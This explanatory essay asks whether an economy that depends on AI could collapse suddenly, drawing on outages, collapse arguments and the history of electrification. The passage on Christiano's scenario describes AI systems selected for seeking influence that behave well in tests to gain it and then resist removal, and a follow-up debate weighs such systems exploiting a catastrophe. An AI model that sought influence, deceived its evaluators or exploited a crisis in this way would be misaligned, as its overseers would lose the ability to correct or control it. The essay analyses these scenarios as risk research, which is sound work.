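# Could a World Economy That Depends on AI Collapse Suddenly? The Arguments and the Comparison with Earlier Infrastructure

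## What it would mean for an AI-dependent economy to collapse

An economy depends on artificial intelligence (AI) when firms, public services and households can no longer do some essential things without it. AI is software that learns patterns from data and uses them to predict, classify, write or decide. The best-known kind is the large language model, which produces text and computer code and runs chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Older kinds, which most people never see, score loan applications, flag suspicious payments and forecast electricity demand. The question is whether such an economy could collapse suddenly if its AI systems failed, or whether the damage would stay local and people would repair it.

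The number of firms that use AI is a poor measure of how much an economy depends on it. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) cites a November 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which about three quarters of British financial firms were already using AI. That figure includes both firms that could perhaps switch the software off tomorrow and lose an hour, and firms that might have to stop taking payments.

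### The withdrawal test

People depend on a system when they can no longer perform a function at an acceptable level without it, because the alternatives are gone or too slow to bring back. A fallback is an alternative that still works, such as manual work, older software, a second supplier or stored goods. One way to test whether a firm or a country depends on an AI system is to imagine removing the system today, without warning, and ask what would stop, for how long, and what would replace it. The test assumes no warning because people would then have only what is already in place, whereas they could rebuild almost anything with five years' notice.

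Shelby, a computer scientist at Oxford who writes for banks and other regulated firms, proposes a similar test. He rates each AI component by how much an important service relies on it and how easily the firm could do without it. On the second scale, a component is substitutable if another model or supplier could take over with acceptable effort and delay. It is degradable if the service could switch to a reduced or manual version without exceeding the firm's limit for disruption, and irreducible if no workable fallback exists. Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" if it exists only on paper, and he counts the component as irreducible. This would apply to a bank that plans for staff to take over when those staff have left or forgotten how to do the work.

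The test comes out very differently for a writing assistant, a fraud filter and a system that runs a power grid.

There is direct evidence about the writing assistant. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten frequent users in South Korea to go without language models for four working days and to write a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use one. Work slowed down. Participants went back to search engines, which they now found laborious, and to other people, whom they were reluctant to bother, though two participants found people more helpful than the chatbot. One stopped polishing her English emails to her professor, and some dropped tasks or put them off until the study was over. The participants still had a fallback, though a slower and worse one, with one exception. An undergraduate was fully dependent on ChatGPT for her coding assignments,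 which she had never done without it. She told the researchers that she would not have taken part if one had been due that week, because she did not think she could do it at all.

The test was mild for the ten volunteers, who knew when it would end and could quit at any time. Six of them were students, whose work can often wait. Italy's sudden ban on ChatGPT was a harsher test. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) uses data from over 36,000 software developers in Italy and other European countries. The ban disrupted production but fell well short of stopping it. It distorted both the quantity and the quality of output, and its effects differed between experienced and inexperienced developers. Users could get round the ban with a VPN, a tool that disguises which country a computer is in, though doing so reduced their productivity.

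The fraud filter is Shelby's own example, slightly adapted. A bank replaces its rules engine, which checks each payment against fixed conditions, with a machine-learning model. If the model becomes unavailable and the bank has kept the rules engine in working order, it switches back and probably catches less fraud for a while. If it has scrapped the engine, it must let payments through unchecked or hold them until engineers build a replacement, since staff could not read every payment by hand. Losing the same model can therefore affect two banks very differently, depending on whether they decided years earlier to maintain their old engines. Shelby calls his examples stylised and does not say how many banks have kept theirs.

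Grid dispatch means continuously deciding which power stations run, and at what output, so that supply matches demand. Suppose a grid operator handed dispatch to an AI system that suddenly became unavailable. If the engineers in the control room could take over with conventional software, consumers might notice nothing. If they couldn't, there would be very little time to respond, because a grid itself stores hardly any electricity and equipment begins to disconnect automatically when supply and demand drift apart. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, adds that tight coupling of AI with infrastructure may let a local disruption spread into previously separate domains. Only the record of real grids can show how often this happens.

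These cases differ largely in how long a function can run on reserves and improvisation compared with how long it takes to restore or replace the service. The test is also less reliable when a single firm applies it, because the firm will count a second supplier as a fallback. If the first supplier serves the whole industry, all its customers will turn to the second on the same day and may overload it, which is one way that one failure causes another. Shelby concedes that no single firm can fully observe this kind of exposure.

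### What an AI service rests on

An AI model is a very large set of numbers fixed by training. It runs on specialised chips in a data centre, which needs electricity for computing and cooling, and requests and answers travel over a network that often belongs to other companies. These layers fail at different speeds. Losing electricity or the network stops the service at once unless there is a backup, whereas a halt in chip manufacturing would leave the installed chips working and would do its damage over months and years. On 18 November 2025, a network failure at Cloudflare, whose software helps manage and secure traffic for about 20% of the internet, disrupted ChatGPT and other AI services for part of the day, according to PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Outage Darkens Vast Portions of the Web*.

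Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, gives the arithmetic of such a stack. If a system needs all N of its components, and component i fails independently with probability F<sub>i</sub>, then the system fails with probability

1 − (1 − F<sub>1</sub>)(1 − F<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − F<sub>N</sub>).

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five layers is down 0.1% of the time. The service is then down about 0.5% of the time, or roughly 44 hours a year, compared with 9 hours for a single layer. Operators can greatly reduce this downtime by duplicating layers, and Manheim grants that modern computer networks are robust because engineers designed them to be. But duplication helps only to the extent that the copies fail independently. Two suppliers that are each down 0.1% of the time would both be down for about half a minute a year if their failures were independent, but a fault in a data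 centre they share could take both down for much longer.

### Four ways in which AI could fail its users

In the simplest sense, collapse would mean that the AI service becomes unavailable. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's chatbot Grok all had outages on the same morning. *ChatGPT, Claude And Grok Hit Outages At The Same Time* (RTTNews, 2026) reports that user complaints about ChatGPT on the tracking site Downdetector rose from more than 5,000 to over 74,000. Microsoft's cloud service Azure also had problems, which led to speculation about a shared cause. Neither that report nor Republic World's *Global AI Blackout* confirms one. *Global AI Blackout* reports that Anthropic identified the cause of its own errors and restored most of its models, while two still lagged. The number of complaints reveals little about which functions stopped. Still, these chatbots were not reliable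 backups for one another that morning.

A system can also keep running while producing wrong results. Shelby imagines a lender that moves into a new group of customers. Its credit model still scores every application on time, and the availability monitors show no problem, but the scores fit the new applicants less and less well. The withdrawal test misses this kind of failure, because a lender with a good fallback may never switch to it if nobody knows that anything is wrong. If many lenders use the same model, they make the same mistakes together.

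A model's maker or a government can also withdraw it. On 12 June 2026, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a US export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company responded the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it had to disable both models for every customer. It had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) explains, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout. According to am.ee's Estonian report, *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), open sessions with Fable 5 ended in an error, and new ones ran on the user's default model or on the older Opus 4.8.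 The episode is strong evidence of how quickly a government can take a model away from the whole world, but weak evidence about dependence, since the public had had Fable 5 for only three days and hardly anyone can have scrapped a fallback in that time.

Finally, the firms behind the service may run out of money. An administrator or a buyer can keep their models and data centres running if somebody pays for the electricity and the staff, and customers will often have had some warning. But the losses also reach lenders, shareholders and suppliers who may never have used the product. These losses could push an economy into recession even if every model still worked.

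### Outage, recession, collapse and extinction

People who argue about AI and collapse often have different events in mind, and the events call for very different evidence.

| Event | What happens | What someone who claims it would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | A service stops for a time and returns before lasting damage is done | That it stopped, and when it came back |
| Recession | Output and employment fall across the economy for months or longer, while basic functions continue | The fall in the national figures, and a link from the AI failure to that fall |
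| Collapse | A population suffers a large and lasting loss of the functions that keep it fed, paid, supplied and governed | Which functions failed and how far, why the fallbacks did not hold, and why restoration took so long |
| Extinction | No human being is left alive | A mechanism that reaches every surviving group, including people who never relied on AI |

An outage can be very large and expensive without being a collapse. On 13 November 2026, a communications failure hit 17 of the 22 major air traffic control centres in the United States and halted take-offs nationwide for about four hours. Gulf News' *First emails, then flights and banks* reports that airlines cancelled about 9,200 flights that day. Protos' *LIVE* (2026) puts the number at 12,500 and reports that the transportation secretary estimated the cost in the billions. By the following Monday, operations were close to normal.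 Even many such outages would not amount to a collapse if service returned each time before the damage became lasting.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that disruption of the world economy does not imply the collapse of civilisation, and that collapse does not imply extinction. They set no numerical threshold for collapse, but anyone who claims that a collapse has occurred has to name the functions, measure their loss and say what would count as enough restoration. They also distinguish duration from recoverability, since a society's capacities might stay low for generations while recovery remained possible. Extinction requires a further mechanism, because people live scattered across the world and differ greatly in how much they rely on infrastructure.

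Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population and eventual recovery is possible. The ruin of a country of sixty million would fall short of that threshold, so the number of people affected is an odd measure of economic collapse. It is better to measure collapse by the functions an economy has lost, which also covers a collapse within a single country.

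### Slow build-up and fast failure

How fast a technology spreads is separate from how fast it can fail. A failure is sudden if it unfolds faster than people and institutions can respond, however long it took to build up. It is gradual if they have time to notice and respond while it happens, even if they don't. The lender with the drifting credit model is failing gradually, even if its managers never check the model.

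Microsoft had the other kind on 12 November 2026, when its email and meeting services and its AI assistant Copilot went down across dozens of countries. Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages* reports that the causes included a months-old software bug. The bug stayed dormant until traffic shifted while server capacity was reduced, which suddenly overloaded the network gateways. Full service took between 24 and 36 hours to return, depending on the account. Protos reports that the failure also broke connectors feeding OpenAI's and Anthropic's services.

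The five-premise argument for sudden collapse requires the same pattern on a far larger scale, with lost fallbacks instead of a dormant bug. Manheim's example is a dairy farm. Decades ago the farm tracked its supplies and orders on paper. Now it uses software on somebody else's servers, and without them the farmer may not know what is in stock or what to order, and may be unable to feed the cows. Manheim thinks the risk is "likely not yet critical". Giving up the paper records does no harm at the time, and years may pass before the servers fail on a day when the farm needs them. Whether the cows then go hungry depends on how much feed is in the barn and how soon the servers come back.

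## The arguments for sudden collapse and for slow decline

E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops* describes a society that gives up its fallbacks long before it needs them. People live underground in single rooms, and a worldwide Machine supplies their air, light, food, music and conversation. They can visit the surface with respirators, but most of them think this is vulgar and pointless. When the authorities abolish respirators, only a few lecturers complain. Nobody alive understands the whole Machine. The people who did left full directions, but each of their successors has mastered only a portion.

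The Machine's services then get slowly worse. The music develops gasping noises, the fruit goes mouldy and the bath water stinks. People complain, a committee promises repairs, nothing happens, and they get used to it. Then beds fail to appear all over the world, and the narrator dates the collapse of humanity from that day. The committee admits that the Mending Apparatus, which repairs the Machine, itself needs repair. Some time later the communication system breaks down everywhere at once, the light and the air begin to go, and people die by the hundred in the tunnels. Forster writes that this happened "without the slightest warning", although one character, Kuno, had predicted it from the signs. So the failure is gradual for a long time and sudden only at the end.

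Forster's story is fiction, so it isn't evidence that any of this will happen. Everything in it also runs on one Machine, so Forster never has to explain why the separate systems of a real economy, with separate owners, would all fail together.

### Why fragility might build up

Manheim starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Manheim argues that a civilisation could collapse without ever drawing a black ball, because useful technologies accumulate and come to depend on one another. His "fragile world hypothesis" is that, if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will grow until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. He is writing about technology in general, of which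 AI is only one part.

"Almost certain" is a weaker claim than it sounds when the time is unlimited, because even a civilisation that never became more fragile would probably collapse eventually. A constant chance of one in a thousand each year adds up to about 63% over a thousand years and 99% over five thousand. The distinctive part of the hypothesis is that the yearly chance rises, but Manheim does not estimate how fast.

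His hypothesis rests on three assumptions, and he says it fails if any one of them is false. First, new technology must keep trading resilience for efficiency in at least one critical system, such as agriculture, communication or transport. Second, economic growth must keep absorbing people's effort, because a society with plenty to spare could easily maintain backups. Third, fragility must stay hard to spot, so that at least some failures come as a surprise. If engineers could foresee every failure, they could build a specific safeguard against each one, which takes fewer resources than preparing for everything. AI might weaken this last assumption if it became good at finding faults, or strengthen it if people understood AI-run systems less well than the ones they replaced.

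Manheim argues that an unexpected fault can still do great damage to computer networks, whose robustness looks like a counterexample. He says engineers prepared the networks for the faults they expected, then cut backups to the minimum that their reliability target required. He contrasts networks with ecosystems, where many different species can do the same job, whereas a technical backup is usually a near copy of the original and may have the same flaw.

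That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks networks are safe. It is a weaker defence of the hypothesis, because it doesn't show that networks become more fragile over time, and their history suggests that people can make them more robust when they decide to pay for it. Manheim doubts that they will pay enough. A firm can lose no more than its own value, however much damage its failure does to others, so it will spend less on resilience than would be best for everyone.

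For a fragile economy to collapse, Manheim says, there must also be no simpler system to go back to, and failures must either trigger one another or come from a single shared point. Failures must also be rare. Frequent small failures would reveal a dependence while people could still undo it, whereas a long period without failures lets them build systems too complex to maintain or replace. Moderate spending on reliability could therefore make matters worse, because the remaining failures would hit larger and more closely connected systems. By this reasoning, the many AI service outages in 2026 did some good if customers responded by keeping a fallback. Manheim acknowledges that his argument requires several uncertain claims to be true at once, though he finds each plausible.

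### A failure too large to recover from

Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, described two routes to catastrophe in 2019, one slow and one sudden. The sudden one starts in training, where developers try huge numbers of variants of an AI system and keep those that score well. A variant that tends to gain influence will often score well, because systems that do a job well are given more work. Testing for good behaviour may not remove it, since behaving well in tests is another way to gain influence. Such systems would spread through business, policing and government. They would mostly be useful, but occasionally one would fail badly. For example, an automated company might take its customers' money and disappear. If people are good at correcting small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that warns them of worse.

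Christiano argues that society eventually reaches a point where it could not recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems go wrong together. He expects this to happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. The shock puts a few systems into conditions unlike any in their training, and they malfunction. This makes the disturbance larger, so more systems meet unfamiliar conditions and malfunction too. Frightened people add their own mistakes. Christiano sees the main difference from an ordinary accident as the influence-seeking AI systems that remain afterwards, which people can probably no longer get rid of. His median expectation, however, was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

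One critic replied that the most influential AI systems would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, and so would have reason to police one another and prevent it. Similarly, the critic argued, humanity might not recover if every world leader launched a coup at once, but that doesn't make simultaneous coups likely, because leaders have no way to bind one another to such a plan.

A defender of the scenario answered that AI systems might expect people to take back influence from them, in which case a catastrophe could leave the systems with more than they would otherwise keep. The defender added that they would not need a firm agreement, since many military commanders became warlords without one during China's warlord era. The two did not settle the matter. The critic still thought that the systems that stood to gain would have to overcome those that did not, which seemed difficult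 if each system was about as powerful as a company and fairly easy if each was as powerful as a country.

The objection applies only to systems that have something to gain. A system that malfunctions because conditions are unfamiliar is not weighing its interests, so the prospect of loss will not stop it. An economy that depends on AI could therefore suffer the cascade that Christiano describes, in which each failure helps to cause the next, even if no AI system ever sought influence. Recovery would be easier in that case, because the cascade would not leave behind hostile systems, which he considers the worst part.

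Another reader made a criticism that seems more damaging, that the scenario is too vague to tell whether society could recover from the shock. It is unclear whether the AI systems would have to control armies, basic infrastructure, or neither. Christiano finds it hard to see how people could withstand such a failure unless they had already made a large and perhaps very expensive effort to reduce their dependence on machines. But he doesn't say which functions would stop, or for how long.

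### Small harms and a trigger

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, focuses on the slow build-up. She defines an existential catastrophe as the extinction of humanity or a decline in its prospects from which it can't recover. Under her "decisive hypothesis", the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event caused by a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person. The standard example is Bostrom's paperclip-making machine, which kills people because they might switch it off or because it can use their bodies as material.

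Under her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions wear down a society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. No single AI system has to be very powerful. Different systems do damage in different places, the damage interacts, and each new disruption becomes harder to correct. She compares the collapse to glass shattering under increasing pressure.

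Accumulative risk therefore builds up slowly, but the collapse that follows is sudden. Researchers often obscure this difference by grouping it with accounts of gradual decline. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines "gradual loss of control" much as Kasirzadeh defines accumulative risk, including a critical event that triggers the catastrophe. But its example is AI displacing workers until they can't afford to live, which could happen without any such event.

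Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one, automated trading makes markets unstable, and governments use AI for mass surveillance. Fabricated images and messages are so common that people no longer know what to believe. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash the markets, riots follow, and years of accumulated distrust make it harder to restore order. AI systems in healthcare and communications start making more serious errors as conditions change. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

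The scenario's trigger is too severe to test the hypothesis well, because the hypothesis is that even a modest disturbance could bring down a society that AI had already weakened. Simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too, so the scenario can't show how much difference the accumulated damage made. A shock that the same society had survived twenty years earlier would have been a better test.

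Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier one, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread fast and far, but since those economies recovered, it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent. Grey and Segerie, who also divide systemic risks into decisive and accumulative ones, mention earlier work that found an irrecoverable collapse possible but extremely improbable. However, an economic collapse can last a long time without being permanent, so someone who fears one has less to prove than Kasirzadeh does.

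She also answers the objection that the accumulative model is too complicated to be useful because nobody could track so many small effects. She thinks the complexity is realistic and gives regulators a reason to monitor how harms add up across sectors and to look for thresholds. That is a sensible research programme, but she concedes that nobody yet knows which early signals would show that a threshold was near. Until someone finds them, the hypothesis will be difficult to test before a collapse.

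### Decline without a crash

In Christiano's slow scenario, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure. A system can learn by trial and error how to get Bob to vote for Alice, because it can check which methods of persuasion work, but it can't learn in the same way how to help Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote. As AI takes over more decisions, the official figures for things like wealth and crime improve but become worse measures of what people wanted to track. For a time people notice this and correct the measures, but later the corrections become too complicated for human judgement. Meanwhile, many people really are getting richer, well-informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong, and a country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. There may be no moment at which people agree that they have lost control.

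No service has to fail in this scenario, or in Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, where competition between companies drives the decline. Companies that adopt software to automate management pull ahead of those that don't. The most automated firms in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade more and more with one another, until they form a "production web" that can run without any outside company. Goods become plentiful and very cheap. Regulators can't follow what the firms are doing, and because consumers appear to benefit, nobody can easily bring a legal case. By the time people realise that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, they rely on the web for basic needs and can't stop it. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

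Critch retells the story with engineering automated before management, and again with banks and regulators that do adapt. In the last version, some people ask their governments to shut the web down, but this would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. All three versions end in extinction, and he concludes that the outcome depends on competitive pressure far more than on who takes which step. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, which gets there whoever is in front. But he wrote all three versions, and in each he assumed that governments fail to restrain the companies. In the first two, governments can't keep track of what the companies are doing, and in the third, countries with strict rules have to loosen them or fall behind. A sceptic would mainly dispute whether governments would really fail.

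He also describes fast variants, such as a "flash war", in which a faulty system for detecting attacks triggers massive automatic retaliation. This failure would be sudden, but the weapons would kill people whether or not they depended on AI.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how people could lose influence even if no AI system tried to take it. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work and partly because people vote and choose what to buy. In the United States, payment for labour has made up about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. If AI replaced most human work, most income would no longer go to workers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. Firms could use their growing wealth to influence law and public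 opinion, making it harder for people to protect their economic position through politics.

In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich and may even become richer, but lose their say over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. Total output grows in both cases, so an economist who looked only at output would see a boom.

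Kulveit and colleagues argue that past societies could treat people terribly but relied on them to keep running, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. An economy that AI could run without people would no longer have that limit. They fear that such an economy could keep running even when people would be better off if it stopped.

The century of stable labour income can support either side. It shows how much people stand to lose, but also that a hundred years of automation did not take it from them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines replaced narrow tasks, such as weaving and arithmetic, so people could move into more complex work, whereas AI may compete with them at nearly all mental work. Their argument depends on this difference and on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies uninterrupted technological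 progress as an assumption of both their scenario and Kasirzadeh's.

### The case for sudden collapse in five premises

None of these authors sets out the case for sudden collapse as a list of premises. Assembled from what they write, it runs like this:

1. Essential functions come to depend on AI.
2. Many of the systems behind these functions can fail together. One failure may cause the next in a cascade, or the systems may share a component, supplier, flaw or update, which makes it a common-mode failure.
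3. The failure unfolds faster than people and institutions can respond.
4. The lost functions are ones that a population can't do without, such as the supply of food, water and power.
5. Restoration time is longer than buffer time. In other words, it takes longer to bring the functions back to a usable level than people can keep going on stocks, reserves and improvisation.

Collapse follows if all five hold for the same functions in the same event. It is not enough for each to be true of some system. For example, a collapse doesn't follow just because a chatbot used by millions of people might fail in seconds and a regional power grid might take weeks to repair.

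| Premise | Accounts of sudden collapse | Accounts of slow decline |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dependence | Forster, Manheim, Christiano and Kasirzadeh all assert it, Manheim for technology in general | Critch needs it, because people can't stop a system that feeds them. Kulveit and colleagues need people to lose their economic role |
| 2. Joint failure | All four assert it, though Forster simply assumes a single Machine | Not needed |
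| 3. Speed | Christiano and Kasirzadeh assert it. Forster has it only in the final breakdown. Manheim argues only that people could not return to older systems in time | Not needed, since people may have years and still not act |
| 4. Vital functions | Forster (air), Manheim (such as agriculture) and Kasirzadeh (such as electricity) name them. Christiano leaves them open | Needed only where people end up without necessities, and then without any breakdown |
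| 5. Slow restoration | All four assert or imply it, and none compares restoration time with buffer time | Not needed |

How quickly a system fails is separate from how long it takes to restore, though the two are easy to confuse. A failure can happen too fast for anyone to stop and still do little lasting harm if engineers repair it before supplies run out. American air traffic, for example, stopped before anyone could prevent it, but take-offs resumed about four hours later. A function might also take months to restore without causing a collapse, if stocks last until then or if it declines slowly enough for people to build a substitute.

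The number of premises also limits how confident anyone should be in the conclusion. If each has an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%. At 50% each, it is about 3%. These figures are only illustrations, and the premises are not independent. For example, an industry that buys from a single AI supplier and dismisses the staff who could do the work by hand makes the first, second and fifth premises more likely.

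The fifth premise has the least support in these texts, although the whole argument depends on it. Manheim comes closest to arguing for it, noting that firms discard old equipment and that techniques disappear when older workers leave. Old software may not help either, because it often won't run on new machines, and the factories that made the old machines are gone. A society might also discover the problem only when it is four or five steps past the last safe design. These are good reasons to expect slow restoration, but they apply only when a society has to return to an older technology. In most repairs, engineers fix the current system and switch it on again.

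The arguments for slow decline don't depend on any of this, but they do require AI systems to keep working. A crash would interrupt the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and might give people back some of their influence, because the economy would need their labour again. So the two predictions partly conflict, though many people worry about both. They also share an early stage. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in a human skill as soon as they believe AI will take it over, which could be well before it does. If so, fallbacks that rely on people could begin to disappear before AI systems were ready to replace them. People who regard AI as a normal technology think it will spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt, which would at least delay the first premise coming true.

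## How electricity and other infrastructure spread, and how AI is spreading

People who compare AI with electricity are usually arguing about speed. Electricity took around half a century to go from a novelty to something American industry couldn't run without. If AI took as long, the first premise of the case for sudden collapse, that essential functions come to depend on AI, would not be true for decades, and people would have that time to prepare.

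### Why electricity spread slowly

Thomas Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882, and companies across North America and Europe soon copied it. But in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) reported that in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving factory machines. He estimated that both shares took roughly two more decades to reach half.

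The table also includes later factory figures from Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), farm figures from the US government's historical statistics, and a figure for homes from IEEE REACH (2018), the engineering institute's history project for schools.

| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Homes with electric light | Farms with electric service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 3% | |
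| 1909 | about 25% | | |
| 1919 | 53% | | |
| 1929–30 | 78% | | about 10% |
| 1940 | | nearly 80% | about a third |

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts along the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The first factories to buy large electric motors put them where the engine had been, kept the shafts and belts, and gained little. Where a plant used a lot of power, a big steam engine was usually cheaper to run. Energy was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so even a large saving on it hardly mattered. ETHW's *How They Won the Market*, an engineering history, concludes that in many industries motors could succeed only if they did something steam could not.

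Electric motors could raise a factory's output, but only after engineers had rearranged the factory. From the 1890s, some plants gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft (group drive), while others gave every machine its own motor (unit drive). Managers could then place machines in the order of the work instead of in rows under a shaft, and cranes could move freely overhead. An engineer who collected manufacturers' reports in 1901 found that output often rose by 20% or 30% with the same machines, floor space and workers.

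Switching to unit drive was expensive. It could require five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. Toolmakers also had to redesign machines built to run from a belt. As late as 1926, a General Electric engineer still recommended group drive for many jobs. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes most of the delay before the 1920s to owners who could not profitably replace old plant that still worked.

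Supply was also a problem, because a large power station produces cheap electricity only if many customers use it, preferably at different hours. Thomas Hughes's *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electricity supply in the United States, Britain and Germany, treats the need to spread demand as a major reason utilities grew and merged. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's utility, combined small companies and their markets into one system. Detroit's utility lent motors to factories and did the engineering for free. David and Wright date the main acceleration in electrification to after 1914–1917, when regional utilities cut real prices substantially and holding companies could raise large amounts of capital.

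The industry also lacked common standards. Edison's stations supplied direct current. Alternating current was cheaper to send over long distances, but for years engineers had no practical way to vary the speed of the motors that used it. By Hughes's count, Greater London had 65 utilities around the time of the First World War, supplying electricity at ten different frequencies. Someone who moved house could find that their appliances no longer worked.

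Households needed a reason to connect, and they had to learn that electric light would not suffocate them or set fire to the house. Lighting alone left power stations idle for most of the day, so utilities promoted irons and other appliances that people used in daylight. Farms waited longest because a utility had to put up a lot of wire to reach each one. Most American farms got electricity only after the federal government started lending money for rural lines in the mid-1930s.

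### How use turned into dependence

A factory that used electricity in 1895 did not necessarily depend on it. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the new motors stood in the basement near the steam engines they had replaced, and both could turn the same shafts. If the current had failed for good, the owners could probably have gone back to steam. A shoe factory in Maine was still using an electric motor to turn line shafts as late as 1962.

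Factories gradually lost the ability to go back to steam power. Those with unit drive had no heavy shafts to support, so builders gave them lighter roofs and walls. Once toolmakers built motors into their machines, an owner could no longer drive them directly with a steam engine. Owners could still run their own generators, and at first most did. In 1909 factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity, but by 1919 they bought the electricity for 57% of it from utilities.

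Multiplying these figures by the electric share of factory drive gives a rough estimate of how much machinery a utility failure could have stopped, about 9% in 1909 (36% of 25%) and 30% in 1919 (57% of 53%). Reliance on outside suppliers therefore grew faster than the use of electric drive, more than tripling in ten years while electric drive roughly doubled. The estimate is too high to the extent that factories kept their old generators after they started buying power.

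Electrification also changed how far a breakdown spread. When the engine failed in a steam-powered factory, every machine stopped. Group drive limited the damage to one group, and unit drive limited it to one machine. Electricity made production within a factory more robust, but otherwise unrelated factories that bought power from the same utility could now all stop together. David and Wright think employers came to value reliable, long-serving workers more because electrified plants were vulnerable to disruption.

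Many people can use a technology without depending on it heavily. According to the same official statistics, the share of American households with a telephone fell from 41% in 1930 to about 31% in 1933, because many families gave theirs up to save money during the Depression. Those families could evidently manage without a telephone.

Satellite navigation spread easily because users needed only a receiver, and later only a phone. The United States declared its Global Positioning System (GPS) fully operational in 1995. In 2010 it switched off a fallback for GPS called Loran-C, a network of radio stations on land that ships and aircraft had used to find their position. In 2018 Congress passed a law calling for a new land-based backup for the time signals that GPS provides.

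Electricity spread slowly enough to give people time to make it safer. The United States had a national electrical code by 1897, when very few homes had electricity, and Wisconsin and New York set up state utility regulators in 1907. Hospitals and telephone exchanges later installed backup generators and batteries. Factories that removed their drive belts often paid less for insurance, because the holes for the belts in floors and walls let fires spread.

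People spent only part of that time on safety. David and Wright describe how utilities largely escaped regulation by town governments in the same period, as holding companies built up regional networks. Electricity became cheaper partly because fewer, larger stations each served more customers. This also meant that more people lost power if a station failed. In November 1965, 83 years after Pearl Street opened, much of the north-eastern United States lost power within minutes.

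### How fast AI is spreading

Estimates of how many people or firms use AI vary widely with the question asked. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of American firms using AI at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026, counting firms that used it in any business function in the previous two weeks. Before November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, so the older figures aren't comparable. TechInformed, reporting on a government working paper, gives just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026.

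Large firms use AI more than small ones do. In Census data, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees use it. Because most firms are small, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts the share of firms using AI at 18% when it counts every firm equally and 32% when it weights firms by employment. Use among individuals is higher. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a November 2025 survey in which about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work.

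McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users.

These numbers are high for a product that appeared in late 2022. *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) estimates that the internet took around five years to reach the adoption rates that AI reached in two, and that electricity took more than 30 years to get from cities to farm households. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) fits growth curves to several technologies and finds the steepest one for language models. Evidence in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) suggests that AI's spread at work is fast but has precedents.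 The paper puts the gap between breakthrough and product at 14 years for electricity and six for both computing and AI, while the next step, from product to standard, has stayed at about four years.

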